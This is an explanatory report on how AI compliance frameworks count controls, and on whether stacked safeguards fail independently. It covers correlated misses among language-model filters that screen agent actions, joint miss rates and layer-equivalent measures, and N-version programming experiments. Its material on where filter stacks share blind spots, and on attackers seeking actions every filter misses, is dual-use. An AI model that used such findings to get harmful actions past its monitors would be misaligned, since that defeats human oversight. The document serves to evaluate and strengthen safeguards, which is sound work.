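# Do AI compliance frameworks count controls or test whether safeguards fail independently?

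## What is the difference between counting controls and showing independence?

An AI compliance framework is a law, a standard or a body of official guidance that sets out what organisations should do to limit the risks of their AI systems. Most frameworks do this by listing controls, such as a written policy, a named risk owner, an activity log or a filter on the system's output. The organisation puts the controls in place, and an auditor, a regulator or the organisation itself then checks that they exist. More controls do not necessarily mean more protection, especially when several of them share a weakness.

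Suppose two firms each let an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and call other software) work on their servers. The first firm passes every proposed action through five filters, all similar language models that decide whether the action looks dangerous. The second uses one language-model filter and a fixed list of forbidden text patterns. An auditor who counts controls will credit the first firm with five and the second with two. But if all five models mistake the same destructive command for routine maintenance, the command runs. A pattern list might have caught it, because matching text doesn't require judging what the command is for.

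The closest measurement of such a case is in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested one pattern list and four language-model filters on 560 agent actions that a good filter should block. The four models together let 19 through, while the pattern list paired with one model let through between 7 and 14, depending on the model. Those counts treat an action that a filter refers to a human as not stopped. If a referral counts as a catch, the four models let through only 5, and only one of the four pairs does better. On 87 of the actions, from a field the pattern list did not target, the list alone missed 46, and pairing it with a model showed no clear advantage over pairing two models. Two safeguards of different kinds can therefore block more than a larger number of similar ones, but a list of measures is not enough to tell whether they do.

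### Controls and safeguards

Risk management usually defines "control" broadly, following the international standard ISO 31000, as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, including processes, policies, devices and practices. The EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces this definition in its *Control* entry, and the *control* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has much the same wording. A note to the ISO definition adds that controls may not always have the effect that people intend or assume. An organisation can therefore list a control in good faith, and meet the definition, even if the control changes nothing.

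A safeguard is a control that acts on the running AI system and can itself stop or catch a harmful outcome. Examples include an output filter, a permission limit that keeps an agent out of the production database, and a reviewer who must approve a payment before it goes out. AI policies, training courses, risk committees, and logs that people read a month later are not safeguards, because they cannot block a harmful action that is about to happen.

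It only makes sense to ask whether two measures fail independently if each one receives individual cases and either stops them or lets them through. A training course receives no cases, so there is no clear answer to whether it fails on the same ones as the output filter. A firm may therefore show an auditor forty controls of which only three are safeguards, and ten more policies would bring the total to fifty without adding a safeguard. Standard-setters already rank measures in a related way. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, the European standard EN 18228 puts inherently safe design first, protective measures second, and user information and training last.

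The other controls are still useful, because someone has to update the patterns, notice when a filter has gone down, and have the authority to take the system offline. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents inside companies, offers some evidence for this from coded public incidents. Among the incidents it assigns mainly to the agent's own control loop, 68% also involved a supervisory mechanism and 83% an engineering-operations mechanism. I would not rely heavily on these percentages. A supervisory mechanism may be a person who could have stopped the action, which makes it a safeguard, and the data leave out incidents that the other controls prevented.

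Yang's experiment provides a smaller and cleaner example. In 50 of 112 batches for one of the four models, the service answered with a different version from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those 50, the only trace of the substitution was a log field recording which model had answered each call. The log didn't stop any harmful action, but without it Yang would have credited the results to the wrong model.

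### Two meanings of "independent"

Stacking safeguards is called defence in depth, and the practice is best known in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in depth* entry describes it as creating several independent and redundant layers of defence, so that safety never rests on one layer alone. Independence and redundancy are separate requirements. Redundancy means that more than one component performs the same function, for example several pumps where one would do (NRC, 2016). The firm with five similar filters has plenty of redundancy, but its filters may not be independent.

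Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it against misuse. They also point out that every technique has failure modes, or particular ways it can fail, and that if all the techniques in a stack had exactly the same ones, the stack would protect no better than a single technique. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

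Failure independence gives a layer its worth. It means that one safeguard's failure on a case does not make another safeguard more likely to fail on that case. Engineers call the opposite a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. For example, five filters trained on similar text could all learn to classify the same dangerous command as harmless.

Compliance texts usually use "independence" to mean organisational independence, the separation of the people who check a system from the people who build or sell it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary standard, defines independence as the freedom of a person or organisation from the control or authority of another. The EU AI Act has a strict version. Under the European Commission's *Article 31* text, the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk systems must be independent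 of the provider, its competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Their assessment staff may not take part in designing, marketing or using such systems. These conditions all concern people and companies, so a body could meet every one of them and still assess a system whose five filters all miss the same inputs.

A legal text can likewise allow for redundancy without requiring safeguards to fail independently. The European Commission's *Article 15* text lets providers achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions", such as backup or fail-safe plans, but does not require the redundant parts to fail on different cases.

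Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that separate teams can no longer be relied on to make separate mistakes once they use the same AI. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 recognises technical, managerial and financial independence between a developer and those who verify its work. Two organisations can have all three and still inherit the same blind spots, because they license the same model or adapt models from a common base. Changing vendors helps only in part, because vendors train on overlapping public data. Ghanem's full claim is that AI systems from one source fail together when they build, defend and test software. The paper labels this a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across all three roles.

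Conversely, one team can write a pattern list and run a language-model filter, and the two may fail on quite different cases even though the same manager is responsible for both. Organisational independence still makes evidence credible, because a provider that tests its own filters has an interest in choosing easy cases, but it does not determine what the tests will find. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal architecture for AI agents that requires both kinds of independence, spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations.

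### Three levels of evidence

An organisation can prove things about its safeguards at three levels. Yang's pattern list, a single filter, can illustrate all three.

Presence evidence is proof that a control exists and that the organisation has documented it. For the pattern list, this would be the file itself, its version number, the date of the last change and the name of the person responsible. A record that someone tested the list also counts if the auditor checks only that the record exists. For example, the *Article 15* compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS turns the AI Act's robustness duty into yes-or-no items. One item is whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded", and a firm can truthfully answer yes whatever the reports found.

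Individual effectiveness evidence shows that one control, tested alone, does what it is meant to do. The main measure of a safeguard is its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through. Yang measured a miss rate of 13.9% for the pattern list. After Yang added patterns for cloud-computing commands, the rate fell by a fifth, to 11.1%. Most of the gain appeared on the cloud test cases, which the people who wrote the new patterns had not consulted.

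Joint effectiveness evidence shows how much harm gets past all the safeguards together. Its measure is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every safeguard in the set lets through. When Yang combined the pattern list with sets of three language-model filters, the new patterns did not change this rate, because none of the actions they newly caught had got past all three models in any set. A firm that reported only the individual miss rate could accurately announce a fifth fewer misses while the same harmful actions still got through.

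Joint evidence bears most directly on harm, and it helps avoid overrating failure independence. A safeguard that fails on different cases from its partner still helps little if it fails often. The pattern list missed more than half of the actions in the unfamiliar field, so even with perfect independence it would have let through about half of whatever its partner missed. Conversely, two filters that tend to fail together can still have a low joint miss rate if each rarely fails.

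The result also depends on what counts as a miss. One of Yang's models had a miss rate of 1.4% when a referral to a human counted as a catch and 9.8% when it did not. Which figure is right depends on whether a human is there to take the referral. Joint evidence also does not replace simpler kinds of evidence. A joint miss rate describes one configuration on one set of test cases, and showing that the same configuration is still running six months later requires presence evidence.

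### What auditors, certifiers and supervisors do

ISO/IEC define conformity assessment, the general term for checking, as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. An audit is one form of it, in which the auditor gathers information about a product, process or management system and evaluates objectively how far it meets the requirements. A note to the definition adds that someone must specify those requirements before the audit begins, which largely explains why counting is so common. If the requirement is to have a filter, an auditor who finds five similar filters can record that each one meets it, but has no ground for objecting that they share a weakness. The ISO/IEC terms also cover testing, in which the assessor determines a characteristic by a set procedure, so a standard-setter could make a joint miss rate one of the requirements.

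ISO's *Conformity assessment* page defines certification, roughly, as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards, and other bodies issue the certificates. An organisation may also assess itself. VDE notes that the AI Act provides for this, under the name "internal control", in most of its listed high-risk areas.

Supervision is ongoing oversight of firms by a public authority with legal powers. A certifier works for a client and checks it against a fixed set of requirements, while a supervisor can demand information, order changes and impose penalties, and the firm cannot switch to a more lenient one.

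Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied all its measures. The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires a provider of a high-risk system to ensure that the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system overall, is acceptable. The European Commission's *Article 3* definitions describe risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. When safeguards are what prevent a hazard from causing harm, that probability depends on how often they all miss the same case, which a list of controls cannot show.

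### Which frameworks bind

The EU AI Act is binding law, most recently amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment postponed them by 16 months for the listed use cases and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Outside bodies can certify organisations against it, and a customer can make it obligatory in practice by writing it into a contract. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute and has no certificate. Bank and insurance supervisors have binding powers over the firms they oversee, but much of what they publish about models and AI is guidance. A firm may formally depart from that guidance but will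 usually have to discuss doing so with its examiner.

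## How much protection does another safeguard add?

The usual argument for stacking safeguards is that their miss rates multiply. If one filter misses 10% of harmful cases and a second also misses 10%, the pair should miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, and a third such filter should bring the rate down to 0.1%. This holds only if the filters fail independently. If they tend to miss the same cases, the second filter adds less protection.

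### Two safeguards on the same cases

An evaluator can score both safeguards on the same set of harmful cases, with 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each safeguard's average score is its miss rate, p1 for the first and p2 for the second. For each case, the product of the two scores is 1 only if both safeguards miss, so the average product is the joint miss rate.

The average of a product always equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance is the correlation, ρ (rho), times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 score with average p is √(p(1−p)). Putting these together gives:

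joint miss rate = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The first term is what simple multiplication predicts, and the second corrects for overlap. If the safeguards fail independently, ρ is 0 and the correction disappears. ρ is positive if they tend to miss the same cases and negative if they tend to miss different ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to stacks of defences around language models.

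If two safeguards each have a 10% miss rate and fail independently, their joint miss rate is 1%. The square root is 0.09, so at ρ = 0.5 the correction adds 4.5 percentage points and raises the joint miss rate to 5.5%, more than five times the independent rate. At ρ = 1, the second safeguard misses exactly what the first one misses, so the joint miss rate is 10%.

The correlation is harder to interpret when the miss rates differ, because it can be modest even if the second safeguard adds no protection. Suppose the first safeguard misses 1% of cases and the second misses 10%, including every case that the first one misses. Then ρ is only about 0.30, because most of the second safeguard's misses are cases that the first one catches. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing correlations across pairs of safeguards without adjusting for their miss rates. They also note that the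 formula applies to two safeguards judging the same input. Deployed safeguards usually run in sequence, and one that rewrites a prompt changes the input to the next one.

Testing safeguards in pairs also doesn't establish how often a larger stack will fail. If three safeguards each miss 10% of cases and every pair jointly misses 5.5%, all three together could miss anything from 1% to 5.5%, so finding the actual rate requires testing the whole stack.

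### Common causes and the beta factor

Engineers who assess redundant pumps or sensors often start from a simpler model, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β (beta) of each component's failures comes from a common cause and that the rest are independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from an engineering software company, describes it as the most basic model of common-cause failure, with the main assumption that the common cause disables every component in the group at once.

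For n safeguards with the same miss rate p, the joint miss rate is then approximately:

β·p + ((1−β)·p)ⁿ

Let p be 10% again and let β be 0.1, so that one miss in ten has a common cause. The common cause contributes 1% however many safeguards there are. With two safeguards, independent misses that coincide add 0.8%, for a total of about 1.8%. The total is 1.1% with three safeguards and 1.0% with ten. Going from three safeguards to ten removes less than a tenth of the remaining misses, while halving β would remove almost half of them.

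The model is useful because it separates the failures that more safeguards can prevent from those they can't. Its weakness is the assumption that a shared cause disables either every component or none. A real cause may disable three out of five, and nuclear risk analysts mostly use more detailed models that allow for this. Users of the model also have to supply a value for β, and safety standards offer procedures for doing so.

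### How many layers is a stack worth?

Yang, whose tests of filters for agent actions appeared in the previous section, proposes a measure that turns a joint miss rate back into a count. It gives the number of independent safeguards that would produce the same result:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two safeguards is the square root of p1·p2. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so two independent safeguards score exactly 2. The pair with a joint miss rate of 5.5% scores ln(0.055)/ln(0.1), or about 1.26, so it provides the protection of about one and a quarter independent safeguards. In the beta-factor example, ten safeguards provide the protection of 2.0 independent ones.

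The lowest possible score depends on the safeguards' individual miss rates. The joint miss rate can't exceed the miss rate of the best safeguard, and it equals that rate when the others also miss everything the best one misses. The minimum score is therefore the natural logarithm of the lowest miss rate divided by ln(g). With equal miss rates, the minimum is 1. With miss rates of 1% and 10%, it is 1.33, even though the second safeguard catches nothing the first one misses. If the minimum weren't reported too, a score of 1.33 would look like a gain of a third of a layer.

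### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers tested the multiplication argument long before anyone stacked AI filters. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 was using two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Much of the case for the method rested on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently.

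*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference version.

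Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The programs' individual failure rates and the reported test statistic imply that there would have been about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs by students from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher or curriculum doesn't obviously explain them. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

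These results also show a limit of the beta-factor model, which assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail at once. Most joint failures involved two, three or four of the 27 programs, and none involved all of them.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They said a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which they found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

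Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published, although they conceded that one of the UCLA experiments may have used deliberately hard inputs. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which served only to screen out unsuitable versions. Both groups' programming problems were small by industrial standards, and UCLA's much longer specification prescribed algorithms, which left less room for diversity.

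Their most important answer was that the critics had counted identical faults rather than coincident failures. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes in different parts of their code. The UCLA group had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. A NASA team ran that test on 20 programs, written by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

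The critics were right that an experiment with students and small programs is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. Knight and Leveson accepted that limit and confined their conclusion to the application they had tested. But the critics offered no evidence that separately written programs fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They generated programs from the same specification with 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the original 200-test screen. On one million tests, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in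 different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the agents had taken the same shortcut, computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

### Hard cases are enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that such results can arise just because some inputs are harder than others. They don't require a shared flaw, such as a common textbook or, for AI filters, common training data.

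Their model concerns programs, but it carries over to safeguards. Imagine all the safeguards that competent developers might build for a task. For each harmful case x, let the difficulty θ(x) (theta) be the share of those safeguards that would miss it. Two safeguards built separately amount to two independent draws from this population, so the chance that both miss case x is θ(x)². Averaging over all cases gives:

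expected joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is again what multiplication predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. So even safeguards developed completely separately have correlated failures whenever difficulty varies. A case that one safeguard misses is more likely to be hard, so the other safeguard is more likely to miss it too.

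Suppose that 90% of harmful cases are easy and a safeguard has a 5% chance of missing each one, while the other 10% are hard and the chance is 55%. Each safeguard still misses 10% of cases overall. Two safeguards both miss about 3.3% of cases, nearly all of them hard. The table compares this result with those of the other two models, in which each safeguard also misses 10% on its own.

| Number of safeguards | Independent failures | Common cause, β = 0.1 | Unequal difficulty |
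|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 0.025% |

With two or three safeguards, unequal difficulty causes more misses here than the common cause does. With ten, the common cause produces more, because each new safeguard has some chance of catching a hard case but none of catching a miss that comes from the common cause. Whether adding safeguards soon becomes pointless therefore depends on why they fail together, and you can't tell why from a correlation measured on one pair. Unequal difficulty would also set a minimum miss rate if some cases were so hard that every possible safeguard missed them.

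The effect can be much larger when failures are rare and concentrated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which all failures occur on 1% of the inputs. A single program fails 0.58% of the time, and two programs fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate expected if they failed independently. In a hypothetical case from Eckhardt and Lee, a majority vote would need 17 programs to reach a reliability target that five independent ones would meet.

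Developers can reduce the overlap by building safeguards in different ways. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to programs developed by different methods, where an input's difficulty can depend on the method. The covariance between the two difficulties then replaces the variance. The pair does worse than independence predicts if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, but can do better if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose the second safeguard in the example above is of a different kind, so that a separate 10% of cases are hard for it and the remaining 80% are easy for both. Each safeguard still misses 10% of all cases, but their joint miss rate falls to 0.75%, below the 1% for independent safeguards.

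This is the theoretical reason to pair a language-model filter with a pattern list rather than with a second language-model filter. However, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way at the time to justify assuming that versions in a real application would fail together less often than if their failures were independent. They concluded that engineers must measure the dependence between versions. Both models also describe averages over everything developers might have built, so a particular pair may do much better or worse.

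Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when those failures must be extremely rare. Filters that miss several cases in a hundred fail far more often than that, and their joint misses are often frequent enough for testers to count.

Two filters can miss the same cases because those cases are hard, even if the filters share no model, vendor or training data. A correlation between their failures therefore does not prove that they share any of these.

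### Correlated but useful, independent but weak

Even when safeguards are correlated, a second one helps whenever it catches anything the first one misses, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the second safeguard catches 45% of the first one's misses, half of the 90% it would catch if the two were independent. This cuts the overall miss rate from 10% to 5.5%.

The programming experiments support this. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined their 27 programs into every possible group of three and took majority votes, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Ron and colleagues found that voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program,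 without which single programs averaged about 173 failures.

A majority vote fails more easily than most safeguard stacks. Two wrong programs out of three defeat a vote, but a harmful action gets past a stack only if every safeguard misses it, provided that each one can block an action on its own. This matters for AI filters that vote, because Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs where more than half of the possible programs fail. When each safeguard can block on its own, adding another cannot increase the number of misses unless it interferes with the others.

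Adding an independent safeguard that fails often can protect less than adding a correlated one that fails rarely. Suppose an operator has one filter that misses 10% of cases and can add either a similar filter, which also misses 10% and whose misses correlate with the first filter's (ρ = 0.5), or an independent filter that misses 60%. The similar filter lowers the joint miss rate to 5.5%, while the independent one lowers it only to 6%. Here the independent filter is the better choice only if it misses fewer than 55% of cases. Littlewood and colleagues likewise point out that adding a very different but much less reliable development method can produce a worse pair than using the better method twice.

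Multiplication-equivalent layers can mislead here because they mainly measure overlap and are a poor guide to how much harm gets through. Two independent filters that each miss half of all cases score a perfect 2 but let through 25% of the harm, while two filters that each miss 2%, with ρ = 0.5, score only about 1.17 and let through 1%.

### The cost in false alarms

Every extra safeguard is also another source of false alarms. A harmful action gets through only if all the safeguards miss it, but one false alarm is enough to block a harmless action. If each filter wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, independently of the others, two filters block almost 10% and five block about 23%. Filters that raise false alarms on the same actions block fewer harmless actions in total, whereas filters that miss the same harmful actions let more of them through.

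Adding up the results of separate tests can still understate how often a stack of safeguards refuses harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around one language model. They estimated from the safeguards' individual results that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83% when they ran it. Harmless test prompts often resemble harmful requests, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower. An operator who finds the false alarms intolerable will probably loosen the filters, which will then miss more harmful requests again. Comparing two stacks is therefore fair only if both block about the same share of harmless actions.

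## Do AI safeguards fail together?

Few people have tested several AI safeguards on the same cases and counted how often they all miss. The most detailed attempt for AI agents is Yang's October 2026 study, the source of several earlier examples. It suggests that language-model filters often miss the same harmful actions, while a pattern list and a language-model filter mostly miss different ones. The evidence for the second finding is much weaker than for the first.

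Yang tested the filters on 1,119 agent actions, such as shell commands and changes to cloud settings. A good filter should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. The pattern list contains 174 text patterns and uses no language model. The four language-model filters ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). A warning counts as a miss if the filter should have blocked the action. Referrals to a human count as catches in what this report calls the lenient count and as misses in the strict count.

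### Which pairs missed the same actions

On the lenient count, the Haiku and Opus filters each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If they failed independently, about 1.1% of those actions, or six, would have got past both filters. Instead, 29 did, or 5.2%. The pattern list missed 13.4%. If it and the Opus filter failed independently, about 1.4% would have got past both, which is close to the seven actions, or 1.3%, that did.

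The other pairs behaved similarly. On the strict count, the correlation between two language-model filters ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 across the six pairs, too high in every case to be plausibly explained by chance. The correlation between the pattern list and each filter ranged from −0.03 to 0.05. By the layer-equivalent measure introduced earlier, any two language-model filters give the protection of about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers on the strict count, all four give about 1.65, and the pattern list plus one filter gives 1.9 to 2.1. On the lenient count, two filters give 1.2 to 1.6 layers, the list plus one filter gives 1.8 to 2.1, and all four filters give about 1.8, though that last figure rests on only five joint misses.

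Yang also examined what an extra safeguard would add to a stack of three language-model filters. For each of the four possible stacks, Yang counted how many of the actions missed by all three filters would be caught by adding either the pattern list or the fourth filter. On the strict count, the pattern list caught 86 across the four stacks and the fourth filter caught 22. On the lenient count, the list caught 31 and the filter 21, but 22 of the list's 31 came from a single stack. A cruder list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, caught nine on the strict count.

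The difference between the two kinds of pair also held when one of the models changed. Yang ran the three Claude filters again with their versions fixed, which meant replacing Sonnet 5 with the older Sonnet 4.6. On the lenient count, the Sonnet filter's misses fell from 95 to 21, while its false alarms rose from 4 to 76 of the 379 harmless actions. On the strict count, two language-model filters were still worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the list plus one filter was worth 1.9 to 2.2. A filter's miss rate can therefore change a lot between versions while its tendency to fail alongside similar filters stays about the same.

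### How far the pattern list's result holds

The test favored the pattern list. Yang also wrote the reports that introduced the list and the test cases, and 473 of the 560 harmful actions come from two collections that the list's developers had used to tune or extend it. The list missed about 6% of those on the lenient count, and 52.9% of the other 87, which came from unfamiliar fields such as cloud services and databases.

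On those 87 actions, the pattern list also caught little that the language-model filters missed. Yang's figures for the lenient count imply that the four filters, each working alone, missed one, one, three and four of the actions. Adding the list reduced the fourth filter's misses to two and left the others unchanged.

This mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases also helps to explain the near-zero correlation. The list's misses cluster in the unfamiliar collection, where the filters missed very little, so pooling the collections makes the misses of the two kinds of safeguard look less correlated. When Yang compared them within each collection, the odds that a filter missed an action were roughly 1.7 to 4 times as high if the list had missed it too. There are too few joint misses to rule out chance, but the results are also compatible with moderate dependence. For pairs of language-model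 filters, the odds of one missing an action were about 7 to 43 times as high if the other had missed it.

Yang then tested the safeguards on a collection of risky code snippets from another team. On the strict count, every safeguard missed more than half of the 558 snippets in the comparison. Pairs that included the pattern list fell about midway between complete overlap and independence, and pairs of language-model filters fell much closer to complete overlap. The ranking was the same as before, but the list no longer looked close to independent. Most of its overlap with the filters came from snippets that were hard for all the safeguards.

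Failing to detect a correlation doesn't show that there is none, so Yang also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data are precise enough to rule out a sizeable dependence. A pair passed the main test if the data showed that a miss by one safeguard changed the odds of a miss by the other by less than a factor of two. None of the four pairs that included the pattern list passed, and three of them had so few misses that they would have failed even if the data had shown no association. All four passed a looser test, which only required a correlation below 0.3, but so did a pair of language-model filters that clearly failed together, so Yang discarded that test as uninformative. Yang set both thresholds before running the tests but after seeing the main results from an earlier round of data.

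Adding patterns for cloud commands cut the list's own miss rate by a fifth but lowered its measured independence from the filters. On the unfamiliar collection, all four filters had already blocked every action that the longer list newly caught, so the number of harmful actions that got past both the list and a given filter did not change. The filters also missed a larger share of the list's remaining misses, and on the strict count the list's score with each filter fell from between 1.75 and 2.05 layers to between 1.56 and 1.88.

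Nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards in Yang's study, and a determined attacker would look for actions that all of them miss. Yang warns operators who face such attackers not to treat a score near 2 as protection. Yang also does not establish why the language-model filters fail together. Hard cases account for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty, and the rest may have causes other than shared training.

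### Do models from different makers make different mistakes?

Using models from different companies, probably the first step for an operator who wants more varied filters, gained little in Yang's tests. On 431 harmful actions, a filter built on a DeepSeek model counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers when paired with each of the other four, on the strict count. Pairs of Claude filters had counted as 1.22 to 1.32 on the full set. The DeepSeek filter paired with the pattern list counted as 1.83.

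Larger studies of language models, though not of safeguards, also suggest that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face it was 42%, compared with 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

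Models from the same company agree on errors more often, but how much more depends on the leaderboard. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect there, with a model one standard deviation above average agreeing with a model of average accuracy about 5 points more often. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8, while one standard deviation of accuracy added only about 1.

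These percentages can't be converted into joint miss rates. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, and even unrelated models will sometimes choose the same one because some are more tempting than others. A filter that should block an action can, in effect, be wrong only by letting it through, so two filters that miss it always agree, and the relevant measure is how often both miss it.

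Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models agree, correcting for their accuracy. The measure is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 if they agree completely. They applied it to 130 models on two multiple-choice tests and compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

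They also had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key, and each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after they adjusted for the graded models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of the answers from a large Llama model from Meta. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

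A language-model filter that checks another model's output does much the same job as these judges. If the two models are similar, the filter may accept the mistakes that the other model tends to make. But Goel and colleagues used exam questions, so we don't yet know whether this carries over to harmful actions.

A follow-up, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), tested a panel of nine models from seven makers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. Together, the nine models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from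 the same maker than between models from different makers, and the three most correlated pairs of models each came from two different makers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors overlap more.

Some of this overlap comes from ambiguous sentences. Kohli simulated panels of ten human answers from the same data, and these were worth only about six independent votes. But the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

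Kohli's result is discouraging for panels that vote, since the majority did about as well as the best single model. It is less discouraging for safeguards that can each block an action alone. The best model was wrong on 28% of the pairs, and all nine were wrong at once on 5%. If those errors were missed harmful actions, a stack of all nine would let through less than a fifth as many as the best model alone, but it would also raise many more false alarms.

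### When similar models write and check the code

Shared errors can also enter while a system is being built, and Ghanem expects similar models to fail together at this stage. If a model's training leads it to routinely write code with a particular flaw, models with similar training will probably accept that flaw when they review and test the code.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure whether safeguards fail together. An evaluator gives the reviewing model flawed code from the model it is supposed to check and flawed code from elsewhere, then compares the miss rates. If the reviewer misses 20% of the flaws in the outside code but 40% of those in the checked model's code, twice as many flaws will escape as one would expect from testing the two models separately.

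The evidence so far covers only parts of the process. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs contained vulnerabilities, and the models erred about equally often and made broadly the same kinds of error. Ghanem also cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, who tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

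When Ron and colleagues repeated the missile-interceptor experiment with AI, using different coding tools reduced shared failures only a little. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs (55%), they failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was 65% for pairs from the same tool. The experiment covers a single specification, so the percentages could be quite different for other software.

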